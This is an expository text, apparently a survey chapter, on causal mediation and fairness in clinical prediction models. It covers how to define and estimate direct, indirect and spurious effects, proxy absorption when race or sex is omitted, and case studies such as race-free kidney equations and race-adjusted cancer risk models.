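The indirect effect has at least three definitions in current use. Pearl holds the direct influence at its starting value and changes only the mediators. Plecko and Bareinboim, and *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), hold it at the new value and change the mediators backwards, from the man's record to the woman's. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) also uses the definition above, which is Plecko and Bareinboim's with the sign flipped.

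| Definition | Formula | Linear example | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl | E[Y(0, W(1))] − E[Y(0, W(0))] | 2 | Direct plus indirect, but only in special cases such as linear models |
| Plecko and Bareinboim | E[Y(1, W(0))] − E[Y(1, W(1))] | −2 | Direct minus indirect |
| Zhang and colleagues | E[Y(1, W(1))] − E[Y(1, W(0))] | 2 | Direct plus indirect |

Pearl's version can also differ in size from the other two. He describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, which works only with aspirin. Without the drug the patient takes no aspirin, and the drug does nothing without aspirin, so its direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone is useless, Pearl's indirect effect is also zero, even though the drug cures the patient. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the whole cure is an indirect effect.

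The sign convention for the spurious effect also varies. Plecko and Bareinboim subtract the observed rate from the hypothetical one in their 2022 work and reverse the order in their 2024 paper.

These differences can lead to mistakes. In an appendix, Kashyap and colleagues define the indirect effect backwards, but their heart attack results fit the opposite sign to the one that definition gives. The direct effect of 7.3 percentage points and the indirect effect of 15.3 add up to the total of 22.6, and they interpret the positive indirect effect as meaning that a typically male record raises the risk.

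For the other three diseases, however, the paper interprets the sign the other way. It takes a positive indirect effect of race on diabetes predictions to mean that a typically White record raises the predicted risk, although White is the starting value there, as female is for heart attacks. If the same code produced all the numbers, Black patients' records raise the predicted risk of diabetes, contrary to the paper's conclusion. A quick check is whether the total effect equals the sum of the reported direct and indirect effects or their difference.

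### Computing the effects from data

*Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists the four assumptions Pearl used to calculate the average of Y(1, W(0)) from data. The standard fairness model already includes three of them by limiting hidden factors. If these three fail, the data no longer determine some or all of the effects.

The fourth assumption, called cross-world independence, is that among people with the same Z, the record someone would have had as a woman carries no information about the outcome they would have had as a man with any given record. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* points out that no randomized experiment could test this, even in principle, because we can't observe the same person's record as a woman and outcome as a man.

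The analyst can give each person a record drawn at random from those of women with the same confounders, instead of their own W(0). *Sharp sensitivity bounds* explains that this removes the need for the fourth assumption and leaves the final formula unchanged. The result then describes a change in the distribution of records and no longer depends on what a particular man's record would have been if he were a woman.

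The formula follows in three steps:

1. Split the average by confounders and records: E[Y(1, W(0))] = Σ_z P(z) Σ_w E[Y(1, w) | W(0) = w, z] P(W(0) = w | z).
2. Use cross-world independence to drop W(0) = w from the inner average, leaving E[Y(1, w) | z].
3. Use the absence of hidden factors to replace E[Y(1, w) | z] with E[Y | X = 1, w, z], the average among actual men, and P(W(0) = w | z) with P(w | X = 0, z), the distribution among actual women.

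Doing the same for E[Y(0, W(0))] and subtracting gives the natural direct effect under the standard fairness model:

NDE = Σ_z Σ_w (E[Y | X = 1, w, z] − E[Y | X = 0, w, z]) P(w | X = 0, z) P(z)

In words, compare men and women who have the same record and confounders, then average the differences, giving each record the weight it has among women. The indirect effect uses men's outcomes throughout and changes the distribution of records:

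NIE = Σ_z Σ_w E[Y | X = 1, w, z] (P(w | X = 1, z) − P(w | X = 0, z)) P(z)

Suppose the record contains only whether the patient had a cardiac test, and there are no confounders. Of the women, 40% had the test, against 60% of the men. Heart attack rates are:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Had the test | 10% | 12% |
| Did not have the test | 4% | 5% |

The direct effect is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 percentage points. The indirect effect is 12 × 0.2 − 5 × 0.2, which is also 1.4 points. They add up to 2.8 points, the difference between the overall rates of 9.2% for men and 6.4% for women.

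The formulas also require overlap, which statisticians call positivity. Every combination of confounders must occur in both sexes, and every record found among women must also be possible among men, so that there are comparable patients of both sexes.

Estimates of discrimination can change greatly with the choice of confounders and mediators. In *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) analysed the same US census data twice. They first treated education as a confounder and working hours as a mediator. Women were about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and the direct effect of gender accounted for about 16 of those points. The second analysis used native country and household relationship as confounders, and hours and occupation as mediators. The gap was about 17 points, but the total causal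 effect of gender was only half a point, and they concluded that there was no substantial discrimination.

The second conclusion is weakly supported. The relationship field includes the categories "husband" and "wife", and almost no women are recorded as husbands or men as wives. Men and women therefore can't be compared within these categories, which violates the overlap assumption. Treating the field as a confounder also counts any effect of sex that operates through marriage as spurious.

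### Effects on the outcome and on the prediction

All of these formulas also work with the classifier's prediction in place of Y. Comparing the effects on the prediction with the effects on Y shows whether the classifier amplifies an existing disparity. In the linear example, a model that predicts X + 2W has the same effects as the outcome. If it predicted 2X + 2W, its direct effect would be 2, double the one in the data.

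Estimating effects on a prediction requires fewer assumptions. The classifier computes its prediction from X, Z and W alone, so a hidden factor can influence the prediction only through these inputs. Cross-world independence also holds automatically, because fixing the confounders and the record fixes the prediction. The main remaining assumption is that no hidden factor connects sex with the record.

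In principle, a perfect probability model should not amplify any of these effects. It would predict E[Y | X, w, z] for every patient, which is the quantity in the formulas, so the effects on its predictions would equal those on the recorded outcome. Plečko and Bareinboim's 2024 definition of a causally fair predictor requires this match along every pathway except those that developers remove, where the effect must be zero.

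The table shows the effects that Kashyap and colleagues found in the diagnoses and in their classifiers, in percentage points and with the signs printed in the paper. It compares men with women for heart attacks and lupus, and Black with White patients for diabetes and schizophrenia.

| Disease | Direct: diagnoses | Direct: classifier | Indirect: diagnoses | Indirect: classifier | Spurious: diagnoses | Spurious: classifier |
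|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.3 | 7.3 | 0.8 | 15.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Lupus | −0.2 | −3.8 | 0.0 | −1.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 1.4 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Schizophrenia | 1.8 | 12.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 | −1.6 | −6.9 |

They report that the direct effect grew by factors of 2.4 to 24. The factor of 24 is for heart attacks, where the direct effect in the diagnoses is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the ratio means little.

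A larger problem is that they measured effects on the classifier's yes-or-no labels. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model predicts a 2% risk for every woman and a 3% risk for every man. The effect of sex on the predicted probability is one percentage point. With a threshold of 2.5%, the model flags every man and no woman, so the effect on the labels is 100 percentage points. The effects on the labels matter if the hospital acts on them, but they can't show whether the model has learned to exaggerate the influence of sex. To find that out, developers should also calculate the effects on the probabilities.

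Analysts can divide a difference in error rates similarly. Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (2018), consider a White defendant who did not reoffend. They change the race the classifier receives, keep his other features fixed, and see whether the prediction changes. Similar comparisons for the mediators and confounders account for the rest of the gap. A hospital that already monitors equalized odds can use this method to find which route causes a violation.

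### Three ways to estimate the effects

**Plug-in regression** applies the formula directly. The analyst fits a model of the outcome given sex, record and confounders, then predicts each woman's outcome as a woman and as a man with the same record. The direct effect is the average difference between the two predictions, adjusted for any difference between women's confounders and the whole population's. In the linear example, a regression of Y on X and W has coefficients of about 1 and 2, and a regression of W on X has a coefficient of about 1. The direct effect is 1, and the indirect effect is 1 × 2 = 2.

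The method works only as well as the outcome model does. When the model has hundreds of variables, analysts usually shrink the coefficients toward zero to avoid overfitting, which can also shrink the estimated effect of sex.

**Inverse probability weighting** needs no outcome model. To estimate the heart attack rate if everyone were male, the analyst weights each man in the data by one divided by the probability of being male given his confounders. If a quarter of frequent visitors are men, each of those men counts as four people.

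For E[Y(1, W(0))], the men must also represent people with women's records, so each man's weight also depends on how much more common his record is among women than among men. In the linear example, this ratio is e^(0.5 − w) for a man with record value w. It is 0.61 for a man with the male average of 1, and 4.5 for a man with a value of −1, which is much more typical of women. The estimate can therefore depend heavily on a few men with unusual records.

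Calculating the ratio directly would be difficult for a record with hundreds of variables, so Plecko and Bareinboim use a rearrangement from earlier work. The analyst trains one model to predict sex from the record and confounders, and another to predict it from the confounders alone, then calculates the ratio from their predicted probabilities.

**Doubly robust estimation** combines the two methods. It starts with the regression estimate and uses weighted prediction errors to correct it. For the average outcome if everyone had X = x, each person contributes:

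μ(x, Z) + 1[X = x] (Y − μ(x, Z)) / p(x | Z)

Here μ is the regression prediction, p is the probability of having X = x, and 1[X = x] is 1 for people with that value and 0 for everyone else. The estimate is right if either the regression or the weights are right. A correct regression has errors that average to zero whatever the weights, and with correct weights the correction term removes the error from a wrong regression.

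The estimator for Y(1, W(0)) has two corrections, one for errors in the outcome model among men and one for errors in averaging its predictions over women's records. Suppose that in the linear example an analyst omits the direct effect and predicts Y = 2W. Plug-in regression then estimates E[Y(1, W(0))] as 0. The men's actual outcomes are on average 1 higher than predicted, so with the right weights the first correction adds 1 and gives the correct answer.

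Analysts usually combine this with cross-fitting. They split the patients into several parts, fit the models on all but one part, calculate the contributions for the part they left out, and repeat this for each part. Flexible machine-learning models can overfit, and cross-fitting avoids evaluating them on the same patients used to fit them.

Double robustness does not help much when all the models are poor. Zhang and colleagues show that the remaining bias depends on the errors of the regressions multiplied by the errors of the weights, a product that is tiny when both are small but not when both are large. They also divide each weight by the average weight, which made the estimates much less erratic in their simulations.

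### Hundreds of mediators

Weighting becomes much harder as the number of mediators grows. If each of 768 independent, normally distributed features differs between men and women by only a tenth of a standard deviation, the features together separate the sexes well even though no single one does. The weights then become so uneven that 100,000 men provide about as much information on E[Y(1, W(0))] as 46 equally weighted men would. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Panel Data with Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2026) similarly warns that overlap can deteriorate rapidly as continuous mediators are added.

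Kashyap and colleagues simulated patients with a known causal structure, using a separate neural network for each causal arrow, so they could calculate the true effects. Doubly robust estimates of the direct and indirect effects had large errors when there were 500 or more mediators. They then tried shortening the record before estimation by keeping the features that differed most between groups, compressing the record with a neural network, or keeping the features that best predicted the outcome.

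The last approach worked best, especially when a feature's importance was measured by how much shuffling its values worsened the predictions. The table compares the average errors with all features and with only the most important 20%.

| Mediators | Patients | Direct effect: all features | Direct effect: top 20% | Indirect effect: all features | Indirect effect: top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
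| 750 | 10,000 | 79% | 46% | 124% | 78% |
| 750 | 100,000 | 32% | 11% | 53% | 18% |
| 1,250 | 10,000 | 43% | 24% | 121% | 65% |
| 1,250 | 100,000 | 10% | 32% | 30% | 93% |
| 1,750 | 10,000 | 50% | 21% | 95% | 35% |
| 1,750 | 100,000 | 26% | 7% | 51% | 12% |

Kashyap and colleagues conclude that selecting features significantly improved the estimates in four of the five settings they simulated. The exception was the setting with 1,250 mediators, where selection made both estimates much worse with 50,000 patients or more. The error in the indirect effect stayed above 80% however many patients there were, so it is a bias.

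The likely reason is that feature selection discarded features that carried part of the indirect effect. When a mediator is missing from W, its pathway counts as direct. Keeping the features that predict the outcome makes sense because a feature with no influence on the outcome carries no indirect effect, but a 20% cutoff may be too strict. Analysts can repeat the estimate with 40% and 60% of the features to see whether the stricter cutoff moves part of the indirect effect into the direct one.

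The simulations also help in judging the real results, because the heart attack, lupus and diabetes models each had 768 mediators, close to the 750 in the first setting. An 18% error in the heart attack classifier's indirect effect of 15.3 percentage points would be less than 3 points, so the effect would still be large. With only 10,000 patients, the typical error would be 78%. With either error, the estimates are too rough to show whether an effect of a few tenths of a percentage point in the diagnoses is real.

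Better estimators may help. *Quadruply robust methods for causal mediation analysis* (Qi and Zhang, 2026) proposes one that remains valid under a wider range of modeling mistakes, and includes a version for data with many confounders and mediators.

### Following one mediator among several

An indirect effect through the whole record may be too broad to act on. Zhang and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of the pulse oximeter alone, a device that estimates blood oxygen from light passed through the skin. It tends to overestimate oxygen in patients with dark skin, so a dangerously low level can go unnoticed. The researchers studied whether this overestimation changes how often and for how long intensive care units put Black patients on invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube.

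They divided the mediators into two groups. V contains the oximeter reading, the more accurate oxygen level from an arterial blood sample, and the difference between them. W contains the other measurements taken after admission, such as laboratory results, temperature and breathing rate. With X = 0 for White patients and X = 1 for Black patients, the effect through V is:

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, V(0, W(1)))]

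The first term is the average outcome if all patients were Black. In the second, they keep the other measurements and the direct treatment they would have had as Black patients, but their oxygen measurements are those of White patients with the same other measurements. Under the study's causal graph, the second term equals:

Σ_z Σ_w Σ_v E[Y | X = 1, w, v, z] P(v | X = 0, w, z) P(w | X = 1, z) P(z)

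The main difference from the earlier formulas is that W and V follow different values of race. The formula also requires that no hidden factor influence both groups of mediators. This is hard to meet in intensive care, where an unrecorded lung problem could affect both oxygen levels and breathing rate.

Zhang and colleagues applied a doubly robust estimator to 37,222 admissions in eICU, a database of hospitals across the United States, and 4,897 in MIMIC-IV, from a single hospital in Boston. The effect through oxygen measurements lowered the ventilation rate for Black patients by only 0.21 percentage points in eICU and 0.46 in MIMIC-IV. The effect on duration was larger, lengthening Black patients' ventilation by 2.3 hours in eICU and 7.4 hours in MIMIC-IV.

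Repeating the analysis without W, which earlier research on oximeters had also left out, exaggerated some effects and could reverse their direction. W contains other measurements that affect both the oxygen readings and the decision to ventilate, so omitting it mixes their influence with that of the oximeter.

The results don't show that faulty readings caused the longer ventilation. V includes both the true oxygen level and the device's error, so the effect may partly reflect real differences in patients' oxygen. Duration is also defined only for patients who were ventilated, and race may influence who is ventilated. To attribute the longer ventilation to the device, researchers would have to separate its error from the patient's true oxygen level.

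Analysts can also divide the indirect effect among individual mediators, as Berarducci and colleagues did for hours and occupation. They switch the mediators from one group's values to the other's one at a time, in causal order, and record how much the outcome changes at each step. When several causal orders are possible, the shares can depend on which one the analyst picks, but Berarducci and colleagues proved that the order makes no difference if the model is linear and the mediators are independent of one another, given the attribute and confounders. Medical variables rarely meet that condition, so an analyst who reports the share of a single test or diagnosis should try more than one plausible order.

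## Leaving out the attribute and removing its direct effect

Deleting the sex field before training is the simplest way to stop a classifier from treating men and women with the same record differently. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness. It removes the direct effect of sex on the predictions, because a field the model never receives can't change its output. But deleting one input also changes how the model uses the others.

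### How other features absorb the influence

In the linear example, the attribute X raises W by 1, and the outcome is X + 2W plus noise. A model that receives both inputs learns weights of 1 and 2. If developers delete X and refit the model, the new weight on W is its covariance with the outcome divided by its variance:

Cov(W, Y) / Var(W) = 2.75 / 1.25 = 2.2

The refitted model predicts 0.4 + 2.2W. Its direct effect is zero, but its indirect effect has grown from 2 to 2.2.

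The extra 0.2 comes from X. People with high values of W are more likely to have X = 1, and at any given W their outcomes are 1 point higher on average. The best possible prediction from W alone is:

E[Y | W] = 2W + P(X = 1 | W)

The probability that a person has X = 1 takes the place of X, which is called proxy absorption. W is a poor predictor of X in this example, so only a fifth of the direct effect comes back in the linear fit. With a better predictor, nearly all of it would. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) cites AI models that can identify race from chest X-rays and cardiac ultrasounds in which people see no sign of it. Deleting the race field from a model that also receives such images may change very little.

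Absorption can even give weight to a feature that had no effect on the original decisions. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, imagine loan officers who set interest rates by salary and race and ignore zip codes. Zip code is correlated with race, but salary is not. A model trained on the officers' decisions without the race field learns to use zip code, with a weight proportional to that correlation. It then sets higher rates for some people because of where they live, which none of the officers did. Banks once did this deliberately, a practice known as redlining.

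Leaving out the attribute also shifts each group's average prediction. In the linear example, the average outcome is 0 for people with X = 0 and 3 for people with X = 1, but the refitted model's predictions average 0.4 and 2.6. The model understates the sicker group's risk if the outcome is illness, but the shift is a partial correction if the direct effect came from biased diagnoses. The numbers are the same in both cases, so developers can't judge the result without knowing where the direct effect came from.

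### Training with the attribute and averaging it out

Grabowicz and colleagues keep the attribute during training, so that the other features don't take over its influence, and remove it afterwards:

1. Train the model with the attribute as an input.
2. For each new person, calculate the prediction once for every value of the attribute.
3. Average these predictions, weighting each value by its share of the population.

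In the linear example, X + 2W becomes 0.5 + 2W, so the direct effect is zero and the indirect effect is 2 again. Refitting replaced X with its probability given the person's record, P(X = 1 | W). Averaging replaces it with the overall share of people with X = 1, P(X = 1), which is the same for everyone and so contains no information about the individual. A hospital also doesn't need to know a patient's sex to make the prediction.

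The method is slightly less accurate than simply deleting the attribute. In the linear example, the mean squared error is 1 for the full model, 1.2 after deletion and 1.25 after averaging. The average predictions for the two groups are also further from the true averages, at 0.5 and 2.5.

Grabowicz and colleagues proved that averaging preserves the combined influence of the remaining features. They tested it on simulated data, gradually raising the correlation between one feature and the attribute. That feature's influence grew with the correlation when they dropped the attribute, but stayed level when they used averaging. Averaging also brought the two groups' rates of positive predictions closer together than dropping the attribute did.

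They also used real data on reoffending, German credit and US census incomes. Most of the competing fairness methods narrowed the gap between groups more than averaging did, but they were significantly less accurate. They also either used the attribute or changed the influence of features correlated with it. The reoffending result is weak evidence about real courts, because the researchers had removed from the data 500 African Americans who did not reoffend, to make the bias easier to see. All the models were logistic regressions, so it is unclear how well the method works with more flexible ones.

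Averaging requires a sensible prediction for every person under every value of the attribute, so it also depends on overlap. In the census data, the model would have to predict income for women recorded as husbands. A clinical model would have the same problem with pregnant male patients.

The method also does not remove indirect discrimination. If salaries already reflect discrimination, the averaged loan model will pass it on. Grabowicz and colleagues warn that developers who do not correct such features could still present their system as fair.

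### Penalizing the direct effect during training

Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020), in *Counterfactual fairness*, worked at the credit company Experian and wanted a method for any model that learns by gradually reducing a loss. (Despite the title, their definition of fairness covers only the direct effect.) Their model never receives the attribute as an input, so its direct effect is zero from the start. The penalty is there to prevent absorption. Training minimizes:

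(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × penalty

A λ of 0 gives an ordinary model, and values near 1 put almost all the weight on the penalty. In its simplest version, the method works like this:

1. Estimate each person's probability of having X = 1 from their other features, and call it p.
2. Fit the recorded outcomes with the equation a + cp + dX, where d is the direct effect.
3. In every round of training, fit the same equation to the model's current predictions.
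4. Penalize any remaining dependence on X, and any slope on p that is steeper than c.

The method removes the direct effect mainly by limiting the slope. Among people with p = 0.7, about 70% have X = 1, so a model without X tends to learn a slope of c + d, and the limit pushes it back to c. Using p in place of hundreds of features keeps the regression fast enough to repeat in every round.

The method assumes that there are no confounders, that both groups include people with every combination of features, and that the direct effect is roughly the same for everyone with the same p. If the last assumption fails, opposite effects among people with the same p can cancel out, and the penalty will miss them.

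In a simulation with 100,000 people, two features were correlated with the attribute but had no influence on the outcome. An ordinary model used them anyway, and their weights shrank toward zero as λ rose. The table shows the results on real data as Di Stefano and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 0.975. The gap is the difference in positive predictions between men and women for income, and between people over and under 50 for credit.

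| Task | Model | Accuracy measure | Before | After | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Boosted decision trees | Share of correct predictions | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Census income | Logistic regression | Share of correct predictions | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Credit | Boosted decision trees | Share of approved customers who repay | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
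| Credit | Logistic regression | Share of approved customers who repay | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Di Stefano and colleagues describe the losses in performance as small, but the loss in the third row is not small for a lender, because the share of approved customers who default rises from 4% to 11%. The penalty barely affected logistic regression on the credit data, and they suspect this is because such a simple model could not absorb much of the direct effect. If they are right, deleting the attribute is riskier with flexible models, which hospitals increasingly use.

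### Dropping the features that differ most

Developers can also delete the features that carry the attribute's influence. Grabowicz and colleagues list this as one option for a feature that the attribute has influenced unfairly. To apply it to a whole record, developers calculate how many standard deviations apart the groups are on each feature, delete the features above a cutoff, and retrain the model. Kashyap and colleagues included feature-selected models as well as attribute-blind ones in their clinical comparison.

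The method is crude. In the linear example, W is the only feature, so dropping it leaves a model that predicts 1.5 for everyone and raises the mean squared error from 1.2 to 7.25. A cutoff also can't distinguish an antibody level that differs because of biology from a referral count that differs because of doctors' habits.

Dropping features can also fail to remove the attribute's influence. In the earlier example of 768 features that each differ only slightly between men and women, a "probability of being male" score based on all of them would rank a random man above a random woman 97.5% of the time. If developers delete a fifth of the features, a score based on the rest would still do so 96% of the time. Dropping works best when the attribute's influence is concentrated in a few features that add little to the prediction. Developers should measure the indirect effect again after retraining,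 since the model may now get the same information from the remaining features.

### Removing race from clinical equations

Leaving out the attribute is already policy for many medical tools. At least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity, according to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, but by May 2026 medical societies had removed it from equations for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a cesarean. KFF's brief *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions moving to do the same.

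The best-known case is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of kidney function calculated from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* recounts that the older equation raised Black patients' results by about 16%, on the conjecture that they had more muscle. In the US, patients can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls to 20. The adjustment turned a result of 18 into 21, so Black patients had to get sicker than other patients before they could start.

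In 2021, a joint task force recommended a new equation without race. It also wanted wider use of cystatin C, another substance in the blood that reflects kidney function, according to the National Kidney Foundation's *Removing Race from Diagnosing Kidney Disease and Addressing Health Inequities*. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that the United Network for Organ Sharing prohibited transplant hospitals from using the race-based calculation in July 2022, and in January 2023 required them to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old equation had delayed. Health systems have nevertheless adopted the new equation unevenly, according to McGovern (2026) in *From Equation to Equity*.

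More than 21,000 people have received corrected waiting times, according to a statement in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). Hooper Lundy's *Corrections to Race-Based Kidney Function Estimates* (2026), a law firm's summary of a study in JAMA Internal Medicine, reports that transplants among Black candidates then rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, without reducing access for other groups. This is good evidence for restoring lost waiting time, but it doesn't show that the new equation is more accurate. Some studies have found that omitting race makes the equation underestimate Black patients' kidney function relative to White patients'. An underestimate can get someone onto the transplant list sooner, but it can also lead doctors to withhold drugs that the kidneys clear.

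The value of a race term in lung function equations depends on the dataset used to test it. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) reports that adding race to an equation that included height cut the average error for Asian people by 48.3% in UK Biobank, a large British research database. In NHANES, a US health survey, adding race raised the error by 1.8% for Asian people and by 22.1% for Hispanic people. The race-adjusted equations had no Hispanic category, so the researchers had to class Hispanic people as "Other".

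Removing race from a formula can also change which providers are rated well. Medicare rates dialysis centers by comparing their patients' deaths with the number predicted by a formula that has included race and ethnicity. In July 2025 Medicare stopped collecting both on several forms, including the one for patients starting treatment for kidney failure. It has not yet made clear how it will calculate future ratings. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) describes a simulation, also published in JAMA Internal Medicine, of what would happen if Medicare dropped race and ethnicity from the formula. The researchers rated 6,895 centers both ways, using data from 2017 to 2020.

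Without them, 27% of the centers with the highest proportions of Black patients moved into a better category. So did nearly 22% of the centers with the most socially disadvantaged patients, while about 15% of centers with fewer such patients moved down. Including race in the formula had evidently lowered the number of deaths expected at the first group of centers. For example, a center with 22 deaths would go from 10% worse than expected to 8% better if the expected number were 20 with race in the formula and 24 without it. The rating gap between centers with more and fewer disadvantaged patients nearly disappeared, although care had not changed at any of them. A patient or doctor who chose a center because of its improved rating would be misled.

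### Cancer models with and without race

Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, studied a risk model in 931,186 women who had regular mammograms. Doctors can use the model to decide how often to screen a woman and whether to offer extra imaging. Advanced breast cancer is about twice as common in Black women as in White women. When the researchers removed race and ethnicity, the model predicted 61% as many advanced cancers as occurred among Black women screened annually, and 128% as many as occurred among Asian women. With race and ethnicity included, both figures were 100%, but a regression with a term for each group produces that result automatically in the data used to fit it.

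Leaving out race had a large effect on decisions. With race included, the model classified 75.3% of the Black women who developed advanced cancer as intermediate or high risk. Without it, the figure was only 47.5%. But including race also put 58.5% of all Black women in these categories, compared with 24.1% without it, and most of them would never develop advanced cancer. The model with race also missed more of the Asian women who did develop it, flagging 6.1% of them compared with 16.7% without race.

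The AUROC showed almost none of this, at 0.682 with race and 0.677 without. Among Black women alone it was slightly higher without race, because a race term raises all their risks together and hardly affects their order. Developers who compare only AUROCs could easily conclude that removing race is harmless.

The results for colorectal cancer are more mixed. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) followed 4,230 patients after surgery. Their model without race was poorly calibrated for Black patients, with predictions too high for those at low risk and too low for those at high risk. Adding race largely corrected this, and the overall AUROC stayed at 0.75. The table shows the errors at a threshold of 5%, which they chose because missing a recurrence is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test.

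| Group | Recurrences missed, without race | Recurrences missed, with race | False alarms, without race | False alarms, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race may harm minority patients. But these percentages are based on small numbers. Based on each group's recurrence rate, including race would catch roughly one more recurrence among Black patients, three among Hispanic patients and five among Asian patients, and miss about ten more among White patients. They also calculated net benefit, which counts correct flags and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. Including race raised it for Hispanic and Asian patients and lowered it for White and Black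 patients. Fitting a separate model for each group did worse than using one model with or without race, with an AUROC of 0.73, probably because the smaller groups had too few patients.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, found a different reason to keep race. They predicted colorectal cancer over ten years in 77,836 adults, 69% of them Black. White participants with a recorded family history of the disease had 74% higher odds of cancer, but family history didn't predict cancer in Black participants. This is likely because the information on Black participants' family history was incomplete. They had more cancer but reported less family history of it, and they more often answered "don't know". *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* found similar differences in the records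 of 522,105 primary care patients.

A model without race must give family history the same weight for everyone, so an empty field counts equally as evidence of low risk in both groups. In Zink and colleagues' study, this model underpredicted Black participants' risk. When they added race and let the weight on family history differ between the groups, Black participants' share of the half with higher predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. Overall AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.613. The result held when they added education, income and insurance to the model.

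The pattern also appears outside cancer. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) tested diabetes models on 477,558 patients and found that leaving out ethnicity made the models underpredict risk for Asian and Black patients and lowered the net benefit for Asian patients.

Keeping race had the opposite effect in a model of hospital admissions. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (Licoppe, An and colleagues, 2026) used 376,211 emergency visits to a Boston hospital. Adding race lowered the predicted chance of admission by an average of 3.1 percentage points for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients, and raised it by an average of 1.9 points for White patients. The overall AUROC barely changed.

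The outcome in this case was a decision by hospital staff, who admitted 43% of White patients and 29% of Black patients. If staff admitted too few Black patients, a model that includes race would reproduce that bias. The data can't show whether they did, because nobody recorded which patients needed to be admitted.

### Whether to keep race as an input

One reason to omit race is that a race term gives everyone in a group the same adjustment, whatever produced the group's average and whether or not it applies to the person. The kidney equation relied on an assumption about Black patients' muscles, and individuals waited longer for transplants because of it. Group averages also reflect the conditions of a particular time and place, which is why an adjustment that helped in UK Biobank failed in an American survey. A race term can also discourage people from looking for the real cause. David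 Jones, a Harvard professor who studies the culture of medicine, told The Markup that people created many of these tools to help Black patients but did not check carefully enough how the tools worked.

The case for keeping race rests first on the patient's need for the most accurate estimate of her own risk. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) summarizes the arguments of the economist Charles Manski and his colleagues. They answer the objection that race is a social concept by noting that prediction requires only a statistical association, not a biological cause. Poverty and poor access to care also make people ill, and race may be the only available sign of these factors when they are missing from the record.

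Leaving out the attribute also affects groups unequally, changing predictions little for the majority while minority patients get most of the inaccuracy. If a model's predictions are right on average across all patients, its errors in different groups must cancel out. When 94% of patients are White, as in the diabetes study, the average error among everyone else is about 16 times as large as the average error among White patients.

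Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different tools. Manski's argument holds within a population and for an outcome that means the same thing in every group. The argument for omitting race is strongest where either condition fails or where a direct measurement can replace race.

| What to check | Favors leaving race out | Favors keeping race |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | A decision or diagnosis that may itself be biased, such as admission | An event that leaves little room for judgment, such as advanced cancer |
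| The other inputs | They measure what race was standing in for, as cystatin C may for the kidneys | They are less complete for one group, as with family history |
| The patients | They differ from the people in the training data | They resemble those people, and every group is large enough to estimate |
| The effect on care | The race term delays care for people who need it | The race term finds more of the people who need care |

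Remedies for proxy absorption are appropriate where there is a good case for omitting the attribute. Averaging race out of the admissions model would keep other features from reproducing any bias in the staff's decisions. In the breast cancer model it would probably do harm, because features correlated with race currently make up for a little of the missing information, and without that the model would underestimate Black women's risks even more.

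## Making predictions unchanged under a counterfactual attribute

Leaving out the attribute, or averaging over it, still lets it influence predictions through the rest of the record. Counterfactual fairness is stricter, requiring that a patient's predicted risk be the same if her sex were different and her record had changed accordingly.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define this as a comparison between two versions of one person. Let X be the attribute, W the record and U the background factors. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

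P(Ŷ(X←x, U) = y | W = w, X = x) = P(Ŷ(X←x′, U) = y | W = w, X = x)

for every prediction y and every other value x′ of the attribute. The left side describes the prediction for the person as she is, and the right side the prediction if her attribute had been x′. Both sides use her actual record and attribute, because these are the evidence about her background factors.

Calculating the right side takes three steps. Suppose a person in the linear example has X = 0 and W = 0.4:

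1. Infer the background factors. Since W = X + noise, her noise is 0.4.
2. Change the attribute, setting X to 1.
3. Recompute everything that follows from it. W becomes 1.4, and the model makes a new prediction.

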